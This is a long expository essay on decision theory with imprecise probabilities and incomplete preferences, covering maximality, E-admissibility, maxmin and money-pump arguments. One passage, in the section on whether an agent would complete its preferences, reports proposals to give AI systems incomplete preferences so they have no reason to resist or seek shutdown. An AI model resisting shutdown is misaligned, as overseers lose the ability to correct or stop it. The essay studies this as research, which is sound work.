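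Every maxmin option is maximal, because an option that is better under every probability in a closed credal set also has a higher minimum value. This can fail if the set isn't closed. If *p* could take any value above 0.4 and up to 0.75, *f* and *h* would tie at 0.4 by the maxmin rule, although *f* would be better under every probability in the set. A maxmin option also need not be E-admissible, as *h* shows. Troffaes also starts by removing any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

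How far the rules differ depends on how much *h* pays:

| Sure payoff of *h* | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | *f*, *g* | *f*, *g* | *f*, *g* |
| between 0.2 and 0.5 | *f*, *g*, *h* | *f*, *g* | *h* |
| between 0.5 and 0.8 | *f*, *g*, *h* | *f*, *g*, *h* | *h* |
| above 0.8 | *h* | *h* | *h* |

They also respond differently to better evidence. Suppose new evidence raises the lower limit on the probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.45. Maximality then forbids *h*, because *f* is now worth at least 0.45, but it still permits *f* and *g*. Under the first three rules, a smaller credal set never adds an option to the permitted list, but maxmin here switches from *h* to *f*, which it previously forbade.

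Even someone who thinks interval dominance permits too much can use it as a first filter, as Troffaes recommends, because it never removes a maximal or E-admissible option. With 100 options, it takes 200 calculations, for the lowest and highest expected utility of each option, whereas maximality takes 9,900, one for every ordered pair.

### Adding a coin toss

Now let the agent toss a second coin, known to be fair, and take *f* on heads and *g* on tails. Whichever way the first coin lands, the agent has an even chance of winning 1, so this mixture is worth 0.5 under every probability in the credal set. The agent prefers it to *h* by exactly 0.1.

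Once the toss is available, maximality and interval dominance therefore forbid *h* and permit *f*, *g* and the mixture. E-admissibility permits the same three, because the mixture ties for best when *p* is exactly 0.5. Maxmin now selects the mixture, whose lowest value is 0.5, instead of *h*.

Schervish and colleagues credit Walley with the general result that maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the agent can choose any mixture of its options and the credal set is closed and convex. To see why, suppose an option *d* is best under no probability in the set, so E-admissibility forbids it. Each probability then favours some other option, though perhaps a different one each time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-person games implies that a single mixture of the other options beats *d* under every probability. The agent prefers that mixture to *d*, so maximality forbids *d* as well.

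The result can fail if the credal set has gaps. Suppose the agent is sure that the probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Let *j* pay 0.6 for certain. If the probability is 0.2, *g* is better than *j*, and if it is 0.8, *f* is better, so E-admissibility forbids *j*. But no mixture of *f* and *g* is better than *j* in both cases, so maximality permits *j* even when the agent can randomize. If the credal set also contained every probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent's preferences would be the same, but *j* would be E-admissible because it is best when the probability is 0.5.

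Walley ignores gaps because they do not affect the prices of gambles, but this reason does not carry over to E-admissibility. Schervish and colleagues show that whether a convex set includes a single point on its edge can determine whether an option is E-admissible, although the unanimity rule yields the same preferences either way. An agent's preferences between pairs of options therefore do not always determine which options E-admissibility permits.

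### Levi against Walley

Levi saw the credal set as the probability functions that the agent has not ruled out for calculating expected utilities. The agent therefore cannot dismiss the case for an option that is best under at least one of these functions, but there is no such case for options like *h* that are best under none. Savage had defended a forerunner of this rule for group decisions.

Under Walley's rule, the trades an agent is committed to making determine its preferences. Our agent would pay nothing to exchange *h* for *f* or *g*, since either exchange could have an expected value as low as −0.2. On this view, it has no reason to reject *h*. The economist Amartya Sen defended maximality for incomplete preferences of every kind. His example was Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Either haystack is maximal and starving is not, so the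 ass can know that it should eat without ranking the haystacks.

The two sides agree that, under every probability in the set, some option is better than *h*. They disagree about whether that is enough to forbid *h* when the probabilities favour different replacements. Avoiding sure loss does not settle this, because maximality, E-admissibility and maxmin all avoid it. Schervish and colleagues call a gamble favourable if a rule requires taking it when the only alternative is not betting. Under all three rules, a favourable gamble has an expected utility of at least zero under every probability in the set. The same is true of any sum of favourable gambles, so no combination of them can lose in every state.

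Levi's rule can forbid the most cautious option. For example, a doctor might be treating a patient who has one of two infections. One drug cures the first infection and does nothing for the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives relief worth 0.49 of a cure in both cases. The doctor knows only that the probability of the first infection is between 0.2 and 0.8. E-admissibility forbids the third drug, even though it is the only one whose expected value does not depend on the unknown probability, and requires the doctor to use a drug whose chance of working may be as low as 0.2. Levi let an agent consider security, meaning how badly an option could turn out, but only when choosing among E-admissible options, which already exclude the third drug.

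Another oddity is that the third, general drug is E-admissible when only one of the specialised drugs is available but impermissible when both are, even though the doctor prefers neither of them to it.

A defender of Levi can answer that the doctor should toss a coin between the specialised drugs. This gives the patient an even chance of a cure whichever infection they have, and 0.5 is better than 0.49. Troffaes makes a similar argument against maximality, that if an agent prefers a coin toss between two of its options to a third, perhaps it should not count the third as optimal.

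Walley's supporters can reply that maximality gives the right verdict once the toss is on the list of options. But whether it belongs there depends on the doctor being bound by the result. If the coin picks the first drug, the doctor faces the original choice again and does not prefer that drug to the general one. The toss is better than the general drug only as a plan adopted beforehand, so the argument works only if there is a reason to carry out such plans. The same issue arises in series of choices.

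Maximality faces a harder problem when the agent cannot toss a coin between *f* and *g*. Suppose the agent can also take either gamble with a charge of 0.1. Maximality forbids both charged versions because the originals are still available. But it permits a fair coin toss between the charged versions, which is worth 0.4 under every probability, exactly like *h*. The agent may thus randomise between two options when it may not choose either one. E-admissibility never allows this. As Schervish and colleagues point out, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its two parts under any given probability, so if neither part is ever best, the mixture is never best either.

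Each rule is therefore hard to accept in some cases where the agent cannot randomise. Maximality is less demanding, since it rejects an option only when the agent prefers another option to it. E-admissibility can reject an option even without such a preference, so it needs Levi's further claim that a choice should be optimal under some probability the agent takes seriously. That claim is plausible if the agent sees the credal set as a list of candidates for its own opinion, but less so if its evidence supports no single probability.

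### Permission without guidance

Both rules may leave the agent with many permitted options. The philosopher Jon Williamson objected in 2010 that incomparability leads to paralysis in decision making, and took this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets were adopted partly to represent agents who cannot compare their options, so a rule that reports a preference where none exists would describe them wrongly. It adds that even a lack of good decision rules would not show that credal sets misrepresent belief.

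Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, takes the reply further. Engineers must design flood defences before anyone knows how often floods will occur, and climate models may not justify precise probabilities. Bradley argues that when uncertainty is this severe, rationality may only rule out some options. A single recommended height for the sea wall could rest on a probability that nobody has good reason to believe, even though it would look more helpful.

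The reply works as a defence of imprecise belief, but it is incomplete as a defence of the decision rules, because the engineers still have to build something. Even when a rule permits several options, some ways of picking among them can be worse than others. If an agent that follows maximality picks among *f*, *g* and *h* with equal chances, its expected utility is (1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.47, whatever the probability of heads. Picking between *f* and *g* with equal chances yields 0.5, so the first method is worse under every probability, even though maximality permits each of its picks.

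Levi added further criteria, such as security, for choosing among E-admissible options. Bewley's inertia similarly guides the choice when there is a status quo. These additions may be reasonable, but they do not follow from the incomplete preference itself. One can make the addition explicit by giving the agent a second, complete preference that it uses only to decide.

### Two preferences with one credal set

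Gilboa and colleagues gave such a model in 2010, in which the agent has an "objective" preference and a "subjective" one. Preferring *f* to *g* is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The first standard applies to each preference separately, as a proof applies to a single statement. The second applies to the agent's preferences as a whole, as consistency applies to a set of statements. "Objective" here means only that people agree, and Gilboa and colleagues consider "intersubjective" more precise.

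Both preferences are transitive, continuous and monotonic, and neither is indifferent between all acts. The remaining axioms are:

| Objective preference | Subjective preference |
|---|---|
| complete between constant acts | complete between all acts |
| independence | independence only for mixing with constant acts |

The objective preference satisfies full independence because anyone who can prove that *f* is at least as good as *g* can extend the proof with the usual argument for independence. The subjective preference may violate independence because the agent may value hedging.

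Two further axioms connect the preferences:

- Consistency: if *f* is objectively at least as good as *g*, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if *f* is a constant act, and *g* is not objectively at least as good as *f*, then *f* is subjectively at least as good as *g*.

These axioms hold if and only if a single closed, convex credal set and a single utility function represent both preferences, the objective one by the unanimity rule and the subjective one by maxmin. The same agent can therefore use Bewley's unanimity rule when it ranks the options, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule when it does not and the agent must still choose.

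The proof bounds the subjective value of each act from below and above. Consider *f*, which is worth between 0.2 and 0.8. It is objectively at least as good as a certain 0.2, because it is worth at least 0.2 under every probability, so by consistency its subjective value is at least 0.2. But it is not objectively at least as good as a certain 0.21, because it is worth less than that under some probabilities. By caution, the certain 0.21 is then subjectively at least as good as *f*. The same argument applies to every certain payoff above 0.2, so the subjective value of *f* is exactly 0.2. In the same way, the two axioms imply that the subjective value of any other act is its lowest expected utility.

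Uncertainty aversion is an axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theorem, but here it follows from caution. Gilboa and colleagues also prove a version with a stronger form of caution, which makes the constant act strictly better. In that version, the subjective preference only has to be complete, transitive and continuous, and its other properties follow from its link with the objective preference.

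One can recover the objective preference from the subjective one by checking which rankings survive mixing. The maxmin agent prefers *h* to *f*, by 0.4 to 0.2. A half-and-half mixture of *h* and *g* pays 0.2 on heads and 0.7 on tails, and its lowest expected utility is 0.3. The same mixture of *f* and *g* is worth 0.5, which reverses the ranking, so the preference for *h* was not objective. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci had earlier shown that the maxmin rankings that survive every mixture are exactly the unanimous ones. But this test gives the same result for an agent whose preferences were complete from the start, so it cannot show that an agent once found the two options incomparable.

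### Is caution a demand of reason?

Consistency is hard to reject, because if an agent can be convinced that *f* is at least as good as *g*, it makes little sense to decide as if *g* were better. Caution is a much stronger requirement, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that accepts it would be embarrassed to strictly prefer a bet to a sure payoff unless the agent could prove that the bet is at least as good.

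One test is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the bet is subjectively at least as good as the sure payoff whenever the sure payoff is not objectively at least as good as the bet. The same argument now raises the value of *f* to its highest expected utility, 0.8. The agent chooses *f* or *g* over *h* and is as consistent with its objective preference as the cautious agent was. Neither version contradicts the evidence, so someone who thinks reason requires caution must explain why the burden of proof should fall on uncertain options. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new drug may have such an explanation, because people expect proof of safety, but one is harder to find for a person choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants.

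Without caution, the subjective preference can take many other forms. If it still follows maxmin, its credal set can be any closed, convex subset of the objective one. For example, an agent that uses the range from 0.35 to 0.65 values *f* and *g* at 0.35 each and still chooses *h*, while one that uses the range from 0.45 to 0.55 chooses *f* or *g*. If the subjective preference satisfies full independence, the range shrinks to a single probability and the agent maximises expected utility. Its objective preference remains incomplete, and the choice of probability may seem arbitrary.

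Gilboa and colleagues note that what counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of judgement, like the significance level in a statistical test. A person who finds maxmin too pessimistic could adopt a stricter standard for including a probability in the credal set, and the theorem would also apply to the smaller set. This weakens the argument that the worst case deserves attention because the set contains only probabilities that the evidence leaves open.

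Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that rational choice aims to avoid ambiguity. Nehring proposes that a rational agent looks for robust options, and that an option's robustness depends on what else is available. Such an agent may legitimately violate the usual requirements for consistency between choices from different sets of options. Insisting on those requirements leads to ambiguity aversion, but only as a "semi-rational" response.

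Gilboa and colleagues themselves regard their axioms as a suggestion, and say that which axioms people accept may depend on culture or personality. Under their definition of subjective rationality, caution applies only to people who would be embarrassed to violate it. It is best understood as a taste, or sometimes as a policy suited to a particular job. The theorem shows how someone with incomplete preferences could come to follow maxmin, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to do so.

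### Between unanimity and a single vote

Another way to rank more options is to require less than unanimity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* studies what it calls generalised Bewley preferences, in which the agent has a collection of credal sets instead of one. It finds *f* at least as good as *g* if at least one set in the collection is unanimous about this:

max over sets *P* of { min over *p* in *P* of [*E*ₚ(*f*) − *E*ₚ(*g*)] } ≥ 0.

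When the collection contains only one set, this rule is Bewley's rule. When each set contains a single probability, it is Lehrer and Teper's rule, which requires only one favourable probability. The family therefore lies between those two rules. All its members satisfy full independence, so it does not lie between Bewley's rule and maxmin.

A panel of three experts, each with one probability function, illustrates the range. Requiring all three to agree gives Bewley's rule, and requiring only one gives Lehrer and Teper's. Majority rule is in between. It corresponds to a collection of three credal sets, each containing the opinions of two experts and everything between them. Suppose the experts give these probabilities for the colour of a ball:

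| Expert | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

By majority rule, a bet of 1 on red is better than the same bet on blue, blue is better than yellow, and yellow is better than red. The preferences are complete but form a cycle.

Majority rule still satisfies a weaker form of transitivity: if a sure payoff *x* is at least as good as an act, and the act is at least as good as a sure payoff *y*, then *x* is at least as good as *y*. Two experts value each bet at 0.3 or more and two value it at 0.3 or less, so the panel finds all three bets exactly as good as a certain 0.3.

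A generalised Bewley preference has this property exactly when every two sets in the collection share a probability. The condition holds for the panel, because any two majorities have an expert in common. It fails for an agent with one set in which the probability of heads runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and another in which it runs from 0.6 to 0.8. The first set makes a certain 0.4 at least as good as *f*, and the second makes *f* at least as good as a certain 0.6, although 0.6 is better than 0.4.

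The matching condition for completeness is that no hyperplane cuts through every set in the collection, because such a hyperplane would correspond to a pair of acts on which the probabilities within every set disagree. With only two states, a preference in the family that satisfies both conditions must be ordinary expected utility. Cycles like the panel's can occur only with three or more states.

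Completeness gained in this way may make it harder for an agent to choose. An agent that follows majority rule prefers some other bet to each of the three bets on colours, so it cannot choose one to which it prefers no other. Under unanimity, the same agent cannot rank the bets and may take any of them. Bewley's preferences are transitive, so a finite list always contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other.

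## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited over a series of choices

An agent may make a series of choices that are each acceptable on their own but together leave it with something it likes less than an option it passed up. The investor from earlier, who cannot rank the ticket on the drug trial against either 40 or 41 dollars, is an example.

### The money pump for incompleteness

Suppose the investor has 41 dollars and knows that two offers are coming, first to swap the 41 dollars for the ticket and then to swap the ticket for 40 dollars. The investor has no preference for or against either trade, so both are acceptable. But an investor who accepts both ends up a dollar poorer with nothing in return. This is a money pump, a series of offers that are each acceptable when made but that leave the agent worse off than it could have been for certain.

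In general terms, A is better than A-minus, B is incomparable to both, and the agent trades A for B and then B for A-minus. The incomparability can come from beliefs or from values. For example, the graduate who could not rank medicine against music might give up music for medicine, and then medicine for music with a 10% risk of an office job.

Complete preferences prevent this. If an investor with complete preferences is willing to give up 41 dollars for the ticket, they find the ticket at least as good as 41 dollars. They therefore prefer it to 40 dollars and refuse the second offer.

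Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes money pumps that merely allow the agent to lose from "forcing" ones, in which rationality requires the agent to go along with the pump at every step. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can face a forcing pump even if it foresees every offer. The investor's pump is not forcing, because the investor could refuse either trade without acting against any preference. Gustafsson grants that it would also be a poor way to make money, since the investor might keep the ticket, and the supposed exploiter would then have only sold a ticket for 41 dollars.

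### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational by constructing a series of offers in which the agent must lose. He begins with the original money pump and concludes that the investor should refuse the ticket.

Giving up 41 dollars and ending with 40 is an irrational sequence of choices. If nothing is wrong with the investor's beliefs and preferences, at least one of those choices must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by then the 41 dollars are gone and the investor is choosing between two things they cannot rank. The mistake must therefore be accepting the ticket. Whether accepting it is a mistake cannot depend on what the investor does later, so it is a mistake even if they keep the ticket.

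Gustafsson generalises this into a principle of precaution. The agent must take X now if the alternative is to choose later between a worse version of X and some Y that it does not prefer to X.

This principle blocks the original pump but exposes the investor to another one. Suppose they have 42 dollars and know that four offers are coming, each of which they will receive only if they refuse the one before:

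| Offer | If the investor accepts | If the investor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 dollars | offer 2 |
| 2 | 40 dollars | offer 3 |
| 3 | the ticket | offer 4 |
| 4 | the ticket, less a 1-dollar fee | 42 dollars |

The investor reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, they cannot rank the two outcomes and might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave them with the ticket less a fee, which is worse than the ticket, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the ticket. By precaution, they would accept.
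- At offer 2, the choice is then between 40 dollars and the ticket, and they might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave them with 40 dollars, which is worse than 41, and could not lead to anything they prefer to 41 dollars. By precaution, they must accept.

The investor pays a dollar at once, although they could have kept all 42 dollars by refusing every offer. The argument relies on these premises:

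- Insensitivity: if the agent cannot compare A and B, it also cannot compare B with some slightly worse version of A, or A with some slightly worse version of B.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. A related premise condemns giving up A and then choosing A-minus.
- Decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, some choice in the sequence is irrational.
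- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Independence from future choices: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where no irrational choice has come first.
- Invulnerability: preferences are irrational if they force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and the four offers are possible.

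For Gustafsson, completeness requires only a disposition to rank any two options on comparing them, not an existing opinion about every pair, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But a graduate who has compared medicine and music at length and still cannot rank them lacks that disposition.

Separability is the most disputable premise. Suppose the investor knows that they always keep what they have when they cannot rank two options. They can foresee that refusing every offer will leave them with 42 dollars, so they seem to have no reason to pay for protection against their own later choices. Gustafsson replies that none of the argument's premises concern what the investor expects to do. Given separability, it would not be irrational for an investor with this habit to break it, so the habit cannot make it rational to refuse.

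This reply counts against the principle of precaution at least as much as it supports paying the dollar. In the original pump, an investor who is certain to keep the ticket is in effect choosing between the ticket and 41 dollars. They prefer neither, yet the principle forbids them to take the ticket.

### Trading only for something better

Bewley's inertia prevents both pumps. An investor who leaves the status quo only for something they prefer never gives up 41 dollars for the ticket, and refuses all four offers in the longer series. They only have to know what they now hold, not remember past offers or foresee later ones. Every trade they make is an improvement, so if their preferences are transitive, they can never end up with anything worse than what they started with.

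Agents who follow inertia can still miss a sure gain. Suppose the investor starts with 40 dollars and can swap them for the ticket, then swap the ticket for 41 dollars. An investor who follows inertia refuses the first trade and keeps 40 dollars, missing the chance to end up with 41. The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this sweetened version of the money pump against John Wentworth's suggestion that agents with incomplete preferences trade only for what they strictly prefer.

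In both versions, the investor ends up with 40 dollars when they could have had 41. Someone who cares only about the final amount has no reason to mind losing a dollar more than failing to gain one. Bewley's theory does not justify the refusal either, because the investor prefers the plan of making both trades. As with the two rain tickets, the two offers are too closely connected for Bewley's theorem on inertia to apply.

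With inertia, the investor keeps 40 dollars, 41 dollars or the ticket, depending on which they start with, so they do not behave as if their preferences were complete.

### Remembering rejected options

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes another defence, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. An investor who has swapped 41 dollars for the ticket then refuses to swap it for 40 dollars, because they have turned down 41. This rule requires the investor to remember what they gave up, but it still allows the first swap.

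If the agent also foresees its options and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. It prefers X, but the rule forbids X and so requires Y. The rule forbids X only because X is worse than A, so by transitivity Y is worse than A too. But then the agent would have foreseen that every option it could reach by turning down A was worse than A, and it would have taken A.

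The investor needs foresight to follow the rule. Suppose they give up 41 dollars for the ticket, and the seller then cancels the ticket and leaves them with a choice between 39 and 40 dollars. The rule forbids both because both are worse than 41.

Gustafsson objects that this kind of rule takes account of a sunk cost, the 41 dollars. If someone offers 40 dollars for the ticket to an investor who paid 41 dollars for it and to another who received it as a gift, the two have the same options and preferences, but the rule lets only the second accept. Thornley can answer that the rule uses the past only to choose between options when the investor prefers neither. The first investor may keep the ticket for any reason, including that they once had 41 dollars. Agents with cyclic preferences can't give this answer, because they can escape a forcing pump only by choosing against a strict preference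 at some point.

The objection is right that the first investor's preferences do not require them to keep the ticket. Like inertia, Thornley's rule gives them a reason to keep it that their preferences do not. Unlike inertia, the rule has no disadvantage for the investor in the original pump, since they can still choose either the ticket or the 41 dollars.

The rule does not by itself help in the sweetened version, because an investor who keeps 40 dollars has not yet turned down 41. Thornley therefore later adopted a broader rule called Caprice, named after a rule that Brian Weatherson had proposed for agents with several probability functions. An agent that follows Caprice does not take a course of action if it prefers another that is available. It accepts the ticket if it knows that the offer of 41 dollars will follow, so it has to foresee later offers when it makes its first choice.

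Such an agent need not behave as if its preferences were complete. In an example of Thornley's, an agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses a slightly improved B. The investor would do the same by trading 41 dollars for the ticket, trading it back for 41 dollars, and then refusing to trade 41 dollars for the ticket plus a dollar. If each choice followed a complete preference, the ticket would be at least as good as 41 dollars, and 41 dollars at least as good as the ticket plus a dollar, so the ticket would be at least as good as itself plus a dollar. However, an investor with complete preferences who foresaw all three offers could also make these choices, as a roundabout way of keeping 41 dollars.

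### Choosing among whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen turns this defence into a set of theorems. A plan specifies what the agent will do in every situation that could arise. At each step, Petersen's agent rules out any plan if it prefers another that is still open to it. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse, at an earlier step, than another of the remaining plans.

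In the original pump, the investor can plan to keep 41 dollars, to take the ticket and keep it, or to take the ticket and then trade it for 40 dollars. The third plan is worse than the first, so the investor rejects it. Once they have taken the ticket, they can no longer keep the 41 dollars, but they still refuse the 40 because that plan was worse at the start. In the sweetened version, the same rule means the investor can't keep the original 40 dollars, but can take the ticket and either keep it or trade it for 41 dollars.

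Petersen's theorems assume, instead of transitivity, only the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. To accommodate this weaker condition, the agent also sets aside any option it finds exactly as good as one it has already excluded. Under this condition, no forcing money pump works when the outcomes of all choices are certain, even if the agent considers one choice at a time.

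Avoiding the non-forcing pumps requires more. Petersen proves that the rule for plans is enough for an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step, and for one that predicts its own later choices by backward induction. Without the clause about earlier steps, an agent using backward induction can still end up with an outcome worse than another it could have had, because it compares only the options at each point. An agent that fixes a plan at the start and always carries it out is safe by definition.

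The results extend to plans with uncertain outcomes. For an agent that keeps reconsidering, the extension holds only if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen uses precise probabilities, so the extended results cover agents with incomplete values but not agents with credal sets, for whom new information creates additional problems.

To avoid exploitation, the agent has to foresee the whole tree of choices and remember which plans were worse at earlier steps. Petersen argues that this does not make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water may walk towards either. Once it has set off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that the mule preferred that option. The agent's behaviour may become more complete over time if it faces choices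 it had never thought of. Petersen proves that this can happen only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it can go.

Wentworth objected that such an agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, because once it has picked a plan it acts as if they were complete. Petersen replied that the same agent, given the same choice again, might pick differently.

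A plan that covers many similar choices shows that each side is partly right. Suppose the investor owns two identical tickets and knows that someone will offer 40 dollars for the first and 42 for the second. Selling only the first is a mistake, because selling only the second leaves them with one ticket and two dollars more. With many tickets and offers, any plan that avoids such mistakes has a cut-off price, above which the investor always sells and below which they never do. They therefore appear to value a ticket at exactly that price. But their preferences do not determine whether the cut-off should be 35 or 55 dollars, and they could choose a different one for their next plan. If the offers came as surprises, the investor might sell at 40 dollars one day and refuse 42 the next.

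### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would gain by committing to more complete ones. Their argument grew out of work on AI safety, where Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. This proposal would fail if the systems later completed their preferences.

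In their example, John and David must share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get several chances to trade their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto any trade. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

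Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up one veto, with a probability chosen so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that on 40 evenings the pair has mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and that on 80 other evenings it has anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. If John never vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second half the time, 40 mushroom pizzas in effect become 40 pepperoni pizzas:

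| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both trades | 40 | 80 | 0 | 160 | 280 |
| The contract, on average | 0 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 320 |
| Veto neither trade | 0 | 40 | 80 | 280 | 280 |

Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A and cannot rank C against either. They argue that if no such trio exists, a single utility function can represent the preferences. Incomplete preferences that pass the test of small improvements would therefore be unstable, because the agent would always gain by making them more complete.

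They acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A pizza's usefulness may change as time runs out or as they learn which offers are likely. They may also disagree about which offers will come, in which case there may be no contract that suits both. A single agent with a credal set faces the same problem, because a contract that keeps the amount of anchovy constant under one of its probability functions may not do so under another.

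Thornley replied that the gain comes from the veto rule, which is a form of inertia. An agent that follows Caprice and knows that an offer of pepperoni will come next accepts the anchovy without any contract. If the agent does not know this, missing the pepperoni gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley takes the argument to show only that a far-sighted designer might give fuller preferences to an agent that cannot look ahead.

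Even the designer gains from adding a preference only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent that cannot rank A and B picks A with probability *p*. Half the time, picking B would have led to an improved A, so picking A is a mistake. The other half, picking A would have led to an improved B, so picking B is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever preference the designer adds.

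Wentworth answered that a far-sighted agent may still not know which offers will come, and that simple examples with known offers are a poor guide to the real world. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain offer as a lottery. In the pizza example, keeping the mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David. If an offer of pepperoni follows the anchovy with probability *q*, accepting the anchovy is worth 1 + 2*q* to John and 3 − *q* to David. Both prefer to accept if *q* is above ½. If *q* is lower, the pair cannot rank accepting against keeping the mushroom, and neither choice is a mistake.

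Much of the disagreement disappears if the pair chooses a policy for all 120 evenings at once. It already prefers the contract to vetoing both trades, so it can adopt the contract without forming new preferences. It still cannot rank the contract against vetoing neither trade, because David does better under the contract and John does better with no vetoes. The example therefore gives the pair a reason to plan, and its trades under the plan may look like those of an agent with complete preferences. But the example gives the pair no reason to settle which of the remaining plans is best. Thornley concedes that an agent like this pair might not object to completing its preferences, so this defence doesn't guarantee that they will stay incomplete.

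### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, directs a similar argument at credal sets. An agent will receive two offers about a coin of unknown bias, one straight after the other. The tails bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The heads bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The agent knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing in between. Suppose its probability *p* for heads runs from 0.1 to 0.8:

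| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails bet only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25*p* | −5 to 12.5 |
| Heads bet only | 15 | −10 | 25*p* − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Judged separately, neither bet is better or worse than refusing it, so maximality permits the agent to refuse each in turn, and inertia even requires the agent to do so. Refusing both leaves it with nothing instead of a sure 5. An agent with one probability never refuses both, because it wants the tails bet if *p* is below 0.6 and the heads bet if *p* is above 0.4.

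An agent that applies maximality to whole plans avoids the problem. It prefers taking both bets to refusing both, so it rules out refusing both but may choose any of the other three plans. E-admissibility gives the same result, and maxmin selects taking both. An agent that has refused the tails bet must then take the heads bet, because it has ruled out refusing both.

Elga considers it obvious that a rational agent takes at least one bet, and argues that no rule for credal sets explains why. One rule treats a range of probabilities like its midpoint, here 0.45, and so values a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads at exactly 45 dollars. Elga objects that evidence too thin to fix an exact probability should not fix an exact price. Under another rule, refusing the tails bet narrows the agent's range to 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent then wants the heads bet. This would make people change their beliefs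 without new evidence, as if putting on a poncho made them confident of rain.

Elga objects to choosing among plans with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She considers the heads bet in two situations, one where she has already refused the tails bet and one where nobody offered it to her. Her choice has the same consequences in both situations, so rationality must require the same of her in both. If she may refuse the heads bet on its own, she may also refuse it after refusing the tails bet.

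This is Gustafsson's separability premise again, and the same reply applies. Sally has no preference between taking the heads bet and refusing it, so if she takes it to complete a good plan, she gives up nothing she cares about. Elga answers that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. But the purpose of Sally's plan is to avoid ending up with nothing when she could have had 5. Still, once she has refused the tails bet and the sure 5 is out of reach, the plan can't give her a new reason to take the heads bet.

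Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, denies that Elga has justified the requirement to take at least one bet. Everyone can agree that taking both bets is better than refusing both, but the agent never chooses between those two plans. It decides on one bet and then on the other, and being rational does not guarantee that it can commit to a plan in advance.

Chandler also proves that a maxmin agent takes at least one bet if it remembers its first choice and correctly expects its beliefs to stay the same and its later choice to be rational. With the range above, a maxmin agent that has accepted the tails bet also accepts the heads bet, because that raises its lowest expected value from −5 to 5. If it has refused the tails bet, it also refuses the heads bet, because that bet's lowest expected value is −7.5. It therefore sees its first choice as one between 5 and 0, and accepts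 the tails bet.

Even with the same foresight, an agent that applies maximality or E-admissibility one choice at a time may refuse both bets. In Chandler's example, the credal set contains two probability functions, one giving heads probability 1 and the other giving tails probability 1, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take or refuse the second bet. Under the first function, refusing the initial bet on tails has an expected value of 7.5 and accepting it has an expected value of −2.5, so both rules permit the agent to refuse. They also permit it to refuse the later bet on heads, because refusing that bet has the higher expected value under the second function.

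In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich also defend maxmin against Elga. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts their point but notes that a maxmin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Maxmin also ranks every pair of options, so although its success shows that an agent can do without a single probability, it leaves open whether an agent can do without complete preferences.

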